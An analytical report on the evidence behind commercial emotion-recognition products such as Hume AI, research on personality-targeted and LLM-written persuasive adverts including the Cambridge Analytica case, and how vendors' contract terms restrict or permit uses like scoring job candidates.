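The closest thing to a recent audit of Hume AI is *EmoNet-Voice* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at several universities and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets. The researchers generated 12,600 clips of emotional speech with an OpenAI audio model, and six people with psychology degrees rated them. Each rater heard a clip along with the name of one of 40 emotions, and marked the emotion as absent, mild or intense.

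The researchers then compared several systems with these ratings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the system put the clips in the same order as the raters and 0 means no relationship. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.42, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio 0.34 and Hume AI's voice model 0.27. For anger, Gemini scored 0.60 and Hume AI's model 0.42. Hume AI's model returned no score for 39 per cent of the clips, and GPT-4o Audio returned none for 28 per cent.

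This comparison put Hume AI at a disadvantage. Its model accepted at most five seconds of audio, while the clips averaged ten. The researchers attributed the missing scores to safety limits on sensitive content, but the emotions without a score include teasing and helplessness, so some were probably absent from Hume AI's list. The researchers' own models, which matched Gemini, were trained on speech from the same generator as the test clips. Hume AI has since replaced its service.

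The raters' disagreement matters more than the ranking. Their consistency was only 0.14, where 1 would be perfect. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling 40 emotions apart rather than to careless rating. Even if they are right, a buyer cannot get a reliable score for an emotion that trained listeners don't agree they hear. Systems did best on emotions such as teasing and anger, and worst on quiet states such as concentration.

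In a companion study, *EmoNet-Face*, the same group (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) had psychology experts rate 2,500 AI-generated faces for 40 emotions, with four experts for each face. Hume AI's face model agreed only slightly with the experts, whose agreement with each other was also low, at 0.20. General-purpose models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, were on average not reliably better than guessing, though a few, such as Gemini, did moderately well. The same model could give different answers when the prompt changed. Because AI-generated faces have no feelings behind them, a test like this can measure only perceived emotion.

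Benchmarks for general audio models have a different problem, because a system can do well on them without listening to the voice. *AHELM* (2025) compares 14 models that process sound with three simpler systems that transcribe the speech and give the words to GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first at detecting emotion, but the three transcript systems ranked second to fourth. Hume AI argues that reading transcripts has a "structural ceiling" because much of the emotion is in the delivery. That is plausible, since a transcript can't record a flat or clipped tone, but a high score on a benchmark like this one does not show that a model has used the tone. The live voice assistants in a June 2026 study by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, quoted in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, relied mostly on the words.

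Newer tests still rely on emotion labels, and often on acted emotions. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) covers 18 systems, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5. One task asks which of two clips expresses an emotion more strongly, and the correct answer is the clip with the higher score in the existing collection. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (2026) tested three Gemini models on acted gestures and voices and found a bias towards positive emotions. A call centre using a model with this bias could miss unhappy callers.

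### Hume AI's current accuracy claims

Hume AI claims on its sales page to have the "highest overall AUC" among 11 systems tested on 32 public datasets. AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well scores separate two categories. For anger, it is the probability that the software scores a random clip labeled "angry" higher than a random clip without that label, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

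On its sales page, Hume AI reports the highest overall AUC of 11 systems tested on 32 datasets. That is a broad test, and better evidence than a single result on a company's own recordings. But the page doesn't give the AUC, which could be 0.95 or 0.65. It also doesn't name the other systems or the datasets, so a reader can't tell whether the recordings were acted or whether any system had trained on them. On 6 October 2026, Hume AI published a technical post about the models' development and evaluation, which is a good place for a buyer to start.

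Software with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when anger is rare. For example, software with an AUC of about 0.88 might catch 80 per cent of angry-sounding calls and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the others. If 20 calls in 1,000 sound angry, it would raise 212 alerts, of which only 16 would be right.

Hume AI claims that its model agrees with experts' intensity ratings on a synthetic-face dataset more closely than any other model it compared. The description fits the dataset from *EmoNet-Face*, though Hume AI's page doesn't name it. If it is the same dataset, Hume AI's newer model has improved a good deal since 2025. Even so, the claim would be about agreement with experts who often disagreed with each other, on faces that aren't of real people.

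### Why agreement with raters can be high and the feeling unknown

If a furious waiter smiles at a rude customer, the software and ten raters may all label him "happy". Adding more raters would not reveal the mistake, because they would all see the same smile.

Hume AI avoids the problem by writing that "emotional meaning is defined by what human listeners perceive", which means the raters cannot be wrong. But in the same article, the company says that a better model could distinguish a customer who is irritated but cooperative from one who is about to leave. The raters' agreement alone cannot support that claim, because it is about the customer and not only about what listeners perceive.

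*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, June 2026) compared the scores of one commercial product, iMotions, with a human rater's judgments and with viewers' own reports. The researchers filmed 148 Korean adults watching clips alone that were meant to cause joy, anxiety, sadness or no strong emotion. On still frames, the software's agreement with an experienced human rater was 0.94 for joy and around 0.7 for other expressions, where 1 is perfect. Its scores were much more weakly related to what the viewers said they felt. The correlation was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.14 for sadness, and the researchers could not distinguish the sadness result from zero.

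These figures are not strictly comparable, because people use rating scales differently, which lowers any correlation with their answers. The sad clips are clearer evidence. The typical viewer rated their sadness at 7.3 out of 9, yet the software's score for negative expressions was 0.18, against 0.17 during the neutral clips. The software may not have made a mistake, since people watching alone may barely move their faces. A more accurate expression detector would have the same difficulty.

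Choi and colleagues also found errors that depended on the viewer's face. They excluded seven of their 158 original participants because the software gave implausibly high readings. When they checked such cases by hand, they found that eyebrow shape or makeup had registered as sadness, large eyes as fear, and natural lip shape as disgust. An employer who did not make these checks would have kept those scores. Women also scored higher than men for positive expressions during the funny clips, although the two groups did not differ significantly in the joy they reported. Software that compared staff on "happiness" would therefore tend to score men lower.

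*Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026) compared FaceReader with people's own reports in two groups. The correlation for how pleasant or unpleasant people felt was 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in the other. Neither group showed a significant correlation for how calm or excited they felt. The link with felt emotion can be strong, but a buyer can't assume it will be as strong in another group.

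### What a buyer would need to see

In 2020, *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* noted that commercial classifiers lacked validation across systems. A buyer would still do best to test a product on its own material. For a call centre, that means trying the current version on its own calls, in the languages and over the phone lines its callers use.

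The evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. To show that its product can identify callers who sound angry, it should have several people label the calls and publish how often they agree with each other. To show that the product can identify callers who are angry, it must ask callers straight after the call. Either test needs enough angry callers. If 2 per cent of callers are angry, it will take about 5,000 calls to find 100 of them.

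The vendor's scores should then be compared with those of cheaper methods, such as a language model that reads only the transcript, or a rule that flags anyone who has waited twenty minutes. If the product beats neither, the call centre gains nothing by paying for it. The results should include the calls that the product refused to score, since leaving out the hard 39 per cent can make it look more accurate. They should also show how many alerts are false when anger is as common as it is in the call centre's actual calls.

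Tests for bias need two parts. The first compares groups, as Hume's committee and the Microsoft researchers ask. Where possible, it should use callers' own reports of their emotions, because raters may share the software's biases. The second changes something irrelevant and checks whether the score stays the same, as the Bavarian journalists did with glasses. A call centre could play the same recording with background noise or through a cheaper microphone. An employer that uses video interviews could repeat the glasses test in an afternoon, before interviewing any candidates.

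## Whether personality-tailored messages change what people do

Employers buy emotion and personality scores to judge people, while advertisers and political campaigns buy them to influence people. A personality profile is worth buying for that purpose only if messages based on it work better than ordinary ones. Cambridge Analytica made the best-known claim that tailored messages work better.

### What Cambridge Analytica sold

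Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of a British group, SCL, which sold voter profiling and targeted advertising to political campaigns. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success in persuading voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*). In its marketing, it claimed to have "over 5,000 data points per individual" on 230 million American adults.

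The personality data came from a Facebook quiz app that the Cambridge academic Aleksandr Kogan ran in 2014. People who took the quiz let the app read their likes, and at the time Facebook also let apps collect the likes of users' friends. Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) puts the app's users at 250,000 to 270,000 and their friends at 50 to 65 million. Kogan's company estimated personality traits for both groups and matched the results to American voter records by name, date of birth and location. It eventually supplied data on about 30 million voters.

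In December 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled unanimously that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data by deception. The app had promised not to collect names or other identifying information, but it collected user IDs that linked directly to people's profiles. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data. Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt, did not respond to the complaint. The ruling did not consider whether the adverts had worked.

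Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), went through 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to reconstruct how the company had used its data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the figure of 5,000 data points per person may have been exaggerated. The letter lists some of the company's files from September 2015. Together they held about 4,100 data points on a voter who appeared in every file, and at most 30 million people could have appeared in all of them. Only ten of the 4,100 data points were psychographic.

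The company's analysts mostly used free, standard machine-learning software. According to the ICO, their models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the models and worried about what the company was telling the public. The ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data.

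The ICO also found that the company had played no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party, and that Kogan's voter data covered only Americans. The belief that it helped the Leave side persists, and in 2024 Simchon and colleagues linked it to the Vote Leave campaign.

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that newspapers had treated the letter as a full report clearing the Leave campaigns, when it was a limited reply to a parliamentary committee. The evidence also had gaps because several senior figures refused interviews and some devices were encrypted or damaged. But nothing in the letter suggests the company ever measured how many votes its personality profiles won.

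### Predicting personality from likes

The idea had a respectable scientific basis. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and a colleague collected Facebook likes, demographic details and test results from more than 58,000 volunteers for *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They reduced the likes to a smaller number of underlying patterns, then used regression to predict each person's traits from them.

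Data Science Lab's summary of a talk on the research reports that the model could tell Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent of cases and gay from heterosexual men in 88 per cent. For openness, its accuracy was close to the consistency of a standard personality test when the same person takes it twice. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* reports later research finding that an algorithm with 300 likes could predict someone's personality more accurately than their spouse could.

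The spouse comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy is usually measured against the person's own questionnaire answers, which the algorithm learns to predict. A husband who correctly judges his wife to be less outgoing than she thinks would be scored as less accurate.

The link between a like and a personality trait also changes over time. Liking *Game of Thrones* may have been a good sign of introversion when the series began in 2011 but a poor one after it became a mainstream hit. A seller therefore has to keep recalibrating the model with new questionnaires.

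### Three experiments on Facebook

Vendors and critics both rely on the experiments in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which tested adverts on more than 3.7 million Facebook users.

Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by the pages people liked, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database of users' likes and questionnaire scores to find pages whose fans scored unusually high or low on a trait. For example, fans of the page "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted, and fans of "Stargate" introverted. The researchers estimated each person's personality from a single like, and argue that a full history of likes would have worked better.

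In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer advertised to extraverted and introverted women for a week. Each group saw some adverts written for extraverts and some for introverts. Women who saw adverts matching their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw mismatched ones, but no more likely to click. The second experiment tested adverts for a crossword app in the same way, using openness instead of extraversion. In the third, the researchers worked out that a puzzle game's existing audience was introverted, and compared the company's usual advert, which promised "intense action", with one that suggested winding down after a hard day.

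The 54 per cent gain in purchases amounted to about five extra buyers for every 100,000 women reached, or one for every 18,800. Of the 1,576,505 women who saw a matching advert, 238 bought something (about 15.1 per 100,000), compared with 152 of the 1,553,488 who saw a mismatched one (9.8 per 100,000). The table gives the same calculation for all three experiments.

| Experiment | Buyers or installs per 100,000, matched advert | Per 100,000, other advert | Relative gain | Extra per 100,000 |
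|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer (against a mismatched advert) | 15.1 | 9.8 | 54% | 5 |
| Crossword app (against a mismatched advert) | 661 | 507 | 30% | 154 |
| Puzzle game (against the usual advert) | 374 | 324 | 15% | 50 |

The 54 per cent is also the gain over an advert written for people with the opposite personality, which a shop would have no reason to run. The third experiment compared a tailored advert with an ordinary one, the comparison that matters to advertisers, and found the smallest relative gain.

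Even an effect too small for any individual customer to notice can nearly halve a company's advertising cost per purchase. The retailer's adverts written for extraverts cost £8.32 per purchase when extraverts saw them and £15.93 when introverts did.

The same figures help to judge the fear that Cambridge Analytica swung the 2016 US election. If its adverts had won votes at the rate the beauty experiment won purchases, reaching all 30 million profiled voters would have gained about 1,600 votes nationwide. At the crossword app's rate, it would have gained about 46,000. Trump won the deciding states, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, by a combined 78,000 votes or so. Voting differs from buying, and campaigns show people many adverts, so these numbers give only a rough sense of scale.

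### Who Facebook showed the adverts to

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the adverts caused the difference. In a letter to the journal, Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that the experiments were not properly randomised, because Facebook's software decided who saw each advert.

Suppose a shop aims two adverts at the same audience, one showing a crowded party and the other a quiet bath. Facebook's algorithm learns from early responses that the bath advert does well with women who often shop online, and shows it to more of them. The bath advert then sells more, partly because the people who saw it were already more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues adjusted for age, but could not adjust for everything Facebook knew about its users.

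The crossword experiment shows signs of this kind of imbalance. Among people low in openness, the matching advert reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926. The whole effect came from this group, since people high in openness installed the app about equally often whichever advert they saw. Differences in bidding or budget could explain the unequal reach, so the imbalance does not prove that the adverts went to different kinds of people. In reply to the letter, Matz and her co-authors wrote that Facebook's algorithm was very unlikely to account for their results.

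Later work supports the objection in general. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that platforms' testing tools send different adverts to different mixes of users, and that advertisers cannot detect the difference. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) tells marketers that an advert may win only because it reached people who were readier to respond. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used these tools and found that most were wrongly described as randomised experiments.

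The three experiments are therefore good evidence that the tailored campaigns sold more, but weaker evidence that matching the wording to personality was the reason. The distinction may not matter to a shop that only wants this month's sales, but it matters a great deal to a company selling personality profiles, because advertisers get Facebook's algorithm whether or not they buy profiles.

### When an uncertain profile meets a small effect

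Psychological targeting can fail because the seller misjudges a person's trait or because a message matched to that trait works no better than an unmatched one. In *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2025) examined trait estimation, message matching and the two combined.

Perla and colleagues found that digital traces predict only about 5 per cent of the variance in personality, and that personality-tailored messages have negligible effects on behaviour. A study's reported accuracy depended more on the quality of its methods than on the kind of model or data it used. When the researchers controlled for flaws in design and evaluation, the combined effect of predicting personality and tailoring messages to it approached zero.

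Five per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If personality scores follow a bell curve, a model that accurate would put about 57 people in 100 on the correct side of the average, compared with 50 by chance. If a matching message persuaded 12 people in 1,000 and a mismatched one persuaded 8, sending the two messages at random would persuade 10 in 1,000, and matching everyone correctly would persuade 12. Matching people using the model's guesses would persuade about 10.3, so prediction errors would remove most of the benefit.

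This calculation applies to ordinary people across the whole range of a trait. Matz and colleagues chose pages whose fans were extreme on a trait, which should have made their guesses more accurate. But this method reaches fewer people, because most people are not extreme and may never have liked a revealing page.

Other reviews are more favourable to tailoring in general. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 702 experiments, found that matching messages to people's motives increased persuasion, with an average correlation of 0.20. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) pooled 53 experiments and found that personalised adverts were generally more effective than generic ones.

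These results conflict less with Perla and colleagues' findings than they seem to. A message can match someone's reason for exercising, or mention a product they looked at yesterday, without an estimate of their personality. The larger reviews suggest that fitting a message to its reader often helps a little, and Perla and colleagues found that guessing personality from online activity adds very little to that benefit.

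### One attribute is enough

Political campaigns already know facts about voters that are easier to establish than the personality trait of openness. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested how much it helps to target messages using several of these facts, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

In 2022, researchers showed more than 23,000 Americans either a video advert or basic information about one of two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. They used the results to train a model to predict which advert would work best for which person. They then showed more than 5,000 other people an advert picked at random, the one that had worked best overall, or one the model picked for them based on one to four personal characteristics, such as party, age and moral values.

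Targeting by a single characteristic was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everybody the best overall advert, and using more characteristics added nothing. If the best overall advert won over 5 people in 100, for instance, a targeted one could win over 8 or 9.

This experiment was randomised, so it avoids the problem with Facebook's algorithm, but it measured support for a policy in a survey, not votes. The benefit varied a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, said targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control". He also pointed out that a company selling products learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, while a campaign seldom finds out how somebody voted.

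The study did not test the Big Five, but it weakens the case for selling personality profiles to campaigns. Many American voter files already list party, so a profile has to improve on targeting by party alone, and adding moral values and ideology did not. *AI meets politics* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to 15 countries, using AI-generated messages tailored to people's political orientation, age or personality.

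According to *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, campaign staff clearly believe in microtargeting, but academic results are "more muted and conditional".

### Adverts written by language models

Simchon and colleagues tested whether language models could write adverts matched to readers' personalities. They started with political adverts that had run on Facebook in Britain and used an earlier model of theirs to score how strongly each text would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated ten adverts for persuasiveness on a five-point scale, then filled in a questionnaire on their own openness.

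Participants rated human-written adverts lower the further the adverts' openness scores were from their own. The researchers then asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite the adverts for people high or low in openness, and tested the ten pairs from each model that differed most. The effect of matching was not statistically significant for GPT-3's adverts (p = 0.057), and was significant but small for ChatGPT's. Someone whose openness was two standard deviations from that of a ChatGPT advert would rate it about 0.06 points lower on the five-point scale than someone who matched it exactly.

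Simchon and colleagues estimated from a simulation that tailoring would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, and pointed out that elections are often decided by smaller margins. At that rate, tailoring messages to the 30 million people Cambridge Analytica had profiles of would persuade about 750,000 extra people, compared with 1,600 at the beauty retailer's rate.

The difference comes mostly from what each study counts. In the simulation, a person counts as persuaded if their rating of an advert passes the midpoint of the scale. Somebody may find an advert for another party slightly more convincing than before and still vote as they always have. The researchers defend using ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes or intentions, but many people could still like an advert without acting on it. The researchers also knew each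 participant's openness from a questionnaire, so their experiment tested persuasion but not the much weaker step of predicting personality.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants. In these studies, messages personalised by ChatGPT were more influential than non-personalised ones.

Whether tailoring works may depend on the topic. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches for people high or low in openness and in conscientiousness. Only one of the four combinations of trait and topic showed a matching effect. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for them more strongly than less conscientious people did.

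The researchers found a likely reason when they read the messages. For less open people, GPT-4 had promoted the smartwatch's health data, calls and payments, while for more open people it had described the watch as "a timepiece of art". It had changed the argument as well as the style, and the artistic argument was worse. In a second experiment, the researchers told the model to mention the same features in every version, and matching effects then appeared for several traits and topics.

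They also found that some message styles suit a topic whatever the reader's personality. Most people preferred an outgoing message about a music festival and a warm one about charitable donations. A company could therefore get part of the benefit by finding out which style suits its product, without profiling anyone.

Participants in these experiments compared two versions side by side, which probably makes small differences easier to notice than in a news feed. The first experiment's sample was also mostly young, highly educated Chinese adults. Still, the results help explain why earlier studies disagree, since a badly written tailored message can do worse than a good generic one.

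These are all single messages that readers cannot answer, whereas a chatbot like the one in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* can argue back.

### Warnings that made little difference

If matching does work, warning people about it might help protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They recruited people in the top or bottom 30 per cent for openness and showed each five adverts that did not match their personality and ten that did. Before five of the matching adverts, a pop-up warned that the text seemed to be in a style chosen to appeal to them. The table gives the average persuasiveness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

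| Study | Participants | Untargeted adverts | Targeted adverts | Targeted adverts with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Targeting raised the ratings by 0.15 to 0.21 points, and in all three studies the advantage mostly remained despite the warning. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had no meaningful effect. This matters for laws that rely on disclosure, such as the EU's rules on political advertising.

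The paper's conclusion is a little too strong. Its analysis treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as practically equivalent to none, but the whole advantage of targeting was not much larger than that. A warning could have removed more than half of the advantage and still counted as having no practical effect. In study 2b, the warning removed more than a third of it.

Every average in the table is below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so even a matching advert without a warning left the typical participant unconvinced. Participants had extreme scores on the trait, so targeting should have worked best on them.

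The pop-up warnings may have failed because participants did not mind being targeted. They knew the researchers were using answers they had willingly given in an earlier survey, which is less alarming than a stranger inferring their personality from their likes. Some may have taken the warning as a recommendation. Carrella and colleagues note that the warnings could still affect outcomes they did not measure, such as whether people share the advert.

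### Matching and manipulation

These experiments did not test whether matching bypasses or exploits people's judgement, so they do not show that it is manipulative. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* says that matching a message to someone's personality without their knowledge is arguably manipulative in itself. On that view, the secrecy is wrong whether or not the message works.

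It is hard to tell from the warning experiments whether tailored adverts get past people's judgement. An advert could keep its influence after people know it was tailored to them because it gets past their judgement, or because it simply suits them. Someone who enjoys quiet holidays would still want the quiet cottage after learning that the agent had guessed their taste. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether people later regretted what the advert persuaded them to do.

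Matz and colleagues recognised in 2017 that the same method could direct people with early signs of depression towards help, or target casino adverts at people whose traits are linked to compulsive gambling. Matz still defends the method in *What Psychological Targeting Can Do* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2023), where she describes it as an effective marketing tool and not brainwashing, and argues for transparency, consent and collecting as little data as possible.

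### What vendors and critics get right

Solsten, which promotes psychological targeting, says that companies using it see "up to" 35 per cent higher conversion rates and 87 per cent higher "content utilization". The first figure is within the range of the Facebook experiments, but "up to" describes the best case, and the claim leaves out what the companies did before. A business that replaced one dull advert with several good ones could improve by 35 per cent without any psychological targeting. The second figure measures how much of a company's marketing material gets used, not whether it persuades anyone.

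The evidence indicates that tailoring messages to people often makes them slightly more effective, which can be profitable for a company that reaches millions. It does not show that a personality profile inferred from online activity is the best way to tailor them. A buyer should ask the vendor to show, in a properly randomised test, that its method beats two cheaper ones: sending everyone the best single message, and choosing a message based on one known fact about the customer.

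Much of the criticism of Cambridge Analytica is justified. It took data from tens of millions of people who had never used the app, and regulators in two countries acted against it. Carrella and colleagues point out that private messages let a party promise different things to different voters without opponents noticing. This danger doesn't depend on personality profiling, because a party could target voters by age and postcode.

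The fear that personality profiling lets its owner control elections has much less support. Such control would require accurate profiles, which digital traces seldom provide, and large effects, which researchers have not found when they measured behaviour. Small effects add up across an electorate, as Simchon and colleagues say, but opposing campaigns can buy the same tools.

However, averages can hide a more serious harm. Five extra customers per 100,000 is trivial for a beauty retailer, but if a casino gained the same five from people prone to compulsive gambling, the campaign might ruin all five and still look like a failure in a meta-analysis. Simchon and colleagues cite reports that Facebook had technology to identify teenagers when they felt "worthless", although it apparently never offered this to advertisers.

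## Whether the companies' commitments bind anyone

A recruiter who scores voices for nervousness, or a casino that looks for compulsive gamblers, can ignore a vendor's ethical principles unless a law, a contract or the fear of bad publicity stops them. The contract is the only one of these that the vendor writes, so it is the best place to check how seriously the vendor takes its promises.

### Hume AI's guidelines and its contract

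Hume AI has promised more than most of its rivals. In an undated podcast interview, written up as *Hume AI's Enterprise Playbook*, founder Alan Cowen said the company requires customers "in our terms of use" to follow the Hume Initiative's guidelines.

The current contract does not match that description. Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 5 October, do not mention the Initiative and contain no rule about inferring emotions, scoring job candidates or monitoring staff. Customers must obey the law and must not do anything that "risks harm to others", but an employer is unlikely to read that as a ban on scoring interviews, because Hume AI advertises its software for interviews.

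The Acceptable Use Policy of July 2025, which supplements the terms, leaves out the same subjects. Hume AI seems to have written it mainly with synthetic voices in mind, since it bans impersonation and cloning a voice without consent. Its bans on "surveillance tools" and on "undermining human dignity" might cover some emotion scoring, but the policy defines neither phrase. Customers must also disclose when they use AI agents, so a caller should learn if the voice on the line is a machine. But the policy does not require customers to tell a caller who is talking to a human that software is scoring their frustration.

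One document still seems to bind customers to the guidelines. Under Hume AI's terms, any guidelines it posts for the service become part of the contract. On its use case guidelines page for developers, the company requires all commercial applications built on its APIs to follow the Initiative's rules. *Hume API*, an index of the developer documentation, still listed that page in June 2026. If the page remains in force, a customer who accepts the terms also accepts the Initiative's rules.

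The rules would be hard to enforce this way. Neither the sales page nor the introduction to the new expression service mentions the guidelines, so a customer could plausibly claim never to have seen them. The Hume Initiative also calls its guidelines "recommendations" and expects them to change, so it is unclear exactly what a customer has agreed to.

Hume AI may close any account at any time, for any reason or none, so it doesn't need an ethics clause to drop a customer. But it has no duty to do so, and a job candidate whom a customer treats badly is not a party to the contract. If the candidate sued Hume AI over the recording, the customer would have to pay for Hume AI's defence.

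Hume AI's larger customers may have different contracts. A signed order overrides the standard terms, and the company treats the contents of these orders as confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot find out whether some employers have accepted stricter or looser rules than the public ones.

### Benchmarks, training data and health information

An outsider could easily test Hume AI's scores against people's descriptions. But the company's terms forbid customers to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Service", so a researcher who bought access would breach them by publishing the results.

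Hume AI publishes such comparisons itself. Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, includes an October announcement that its face model outscored 25 others on a public benchmark and a November comparison of a new audio model with ten rivals. If a call centre got worse results on its own recordings, it could not disclose those results. The restriction does not apply where the law forbids it, but few customers would want to go to arbitration to find out whether that exception covers them.

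The terms also give Hume AI a perpetual licence to use customers' data, including their recordings, to train and improve its products and develop new ones. This conflicts with Hume AI's *API Data Usage Policy* (2023), which was still online at the end of October 2026 and rules out training on data that customers submit. The clause that brings the guidelines into the contract may also bring in this older policy, though Hume AI could reply that the newer terms replaced it. A customer that wants its calls kept out of the training data would be safer getting that in a signed order.

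Hume AI wrote in an early blog post that it trained its models on data from hundreds of thousands of consenting participants. Under the licence, a caller's voice could be added to that data, though the licence does not prove that Hume AI trains on anyone's calls. The licence also shifts responsibility for consent to the customer, which must guarantee that it has any consent needed. A recorded message that the call "may be used for quality purposes" would be a poor substitute for the informed agreement that the Initiative asks for.

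Hume AI bars customers from using its service with medical records or with the "special categories" of data in EU privacy law, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The same clause frees Hume AI from liability if customers use such data anyway. A call centre can't easily comply, because a caller who mentions chemotherapy to explain a missed payment puts health information in the recording.

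On 6 October, the day after it updated the terms, Hume AI suggested that developers use its new scores to build and test interactions in "health and aged-care settings". They could perhaps do so with volunteers who never mention their health, but that would be an unrealistic test of a product for a care home.

### What Hume AI now advertises

Hume AI closed its old expression service in June 2026 and announced the replacement in October. Its sales page lists job interviews and sales coaching as uses, and the announcement also suggested that call centres use the scores to pick calls for quality checks and staff coaching. The software would then measure employees as well as customers.

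A more flexible product, the Audio Decision API, followed on 2 November. Customers write their own questions about a recording and list the possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. One of Hume AI's examples is "How patient does the agent sound?" Customers can therefore choose what to measure, whereas the expression service limits them to Hume AI's fixed list of labels. A recruiter could ask whether a candidate sounds dishonest, and the published terms contain no rule against it.

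The model predicts how listeners would answer, which is consistent with Hume AI's claim to measure only perceived emotion. Most of its sample questions are about how somebody *sounds*. But the launch announcement also includes "identifying if the caller is frustrated", the inference that Hume AI tells developers not to make.

Hume AI's involvement in hiring isn't new either. Its *Voice AI for Recruiting*, which Plushcap's *Hume Blog* dates to April 2025, describes Nancy AI, an automated recruiter that uses Hume AI's voice technology to interview candidates and also offers psychometric assessments. Talking to candidates is different from scoring them, so this does not in itself breach the Initiative's rules. It does suggest that the interview use on the current sales page was more than an isolated marketing idea.

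The guidelines may have become less prominent because the business changed. Hume AI now describes itself mainly as a supplier of data and evaluation for voice AI, and Google has hired some of its staff. The published documents don't show that anyone decided to abandon the guidelines, but new customers are now much less likely to come across them.

### A vendor with stricter terms

MorphCast, whose face-analysis software was among the eight products Dupré and colleagues compared, has firmer rules. Under its *Terms Of Use* (2026), a customer who opens an account accepts the company's ethical code. Customers may not use the software to infer the emotions of employees, contractors or job candidates for decisions about hiring, performance, discipline or dismissal. The ban applies in every country, with an exception for medical or safety purposes that the customer must document in advance. A breach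 can end the customer's licence immediately.

The table compares the two companies' published terms.

| Subject | Hume AI | MorphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical guidelines | Part of the contract only through a general clause on posted guidelines | Named in the contract |
| Scoring job candidates | No specific restriction, and advertised as a use | Banned as a basis for employment decisions |
| Telling people about the analysis | No specific duty to mention emotion scoring | Required before the analysis starts, with a right to decline |
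| Use of recordings | Licence to train on customers' data | Images of faces stay on the user's device |
| Publishing test results | Banned | Banned without the company's consent |

MorphCast's rule on employment depends on the customer's purpose, which leaves a gap. The company sells a plug-in that shows attention, engagement and emotion during Zoom meetings. A manager who uses it to see which staff look bored, but bases no formal decision on the scores, may not be breaking the rule. The staff would probably still feel they had to look interested.

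MorphCast's privacy protections also make its rules harder to enforce. Because the analysis runs on the user's own device, the company receives no faces or individual scores, so it can't see whether a customer is ranking job candidates. It can demand information about how a customer uses the software and suspend the licence if the customer refuses, but it needs a reason to ask.

### HireVue

HireVue once analyzed candidates' faces in its video interviews. According to MIT Technology Review's *Emotion AI researchers say overblown claims give their work a bad name* (2020), the company claimed to calculate an "employability score" and to tell employers whether a candidate was tenacious or worked well in a team. The article found no strong, peer-reviewed evidence that facial expressions can identify the best workers, partly because companies kept their methods secret.

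The US privacy group EPIC filed a complaint, *In re HireVue*, with the Federal Trade Commission on 6 November 2019. It accused HireVue of unfair and deceptive practices, including falsely denying that it used facial recognition. Part of this dispute may have been about definitions, since "facial recognition" often means identifying a person, while HireVue's software assessed people whose names the employer already knew. EPIC also argued that the company's secret algorithm fell short of international standards for AI, such as the OECD's principles.

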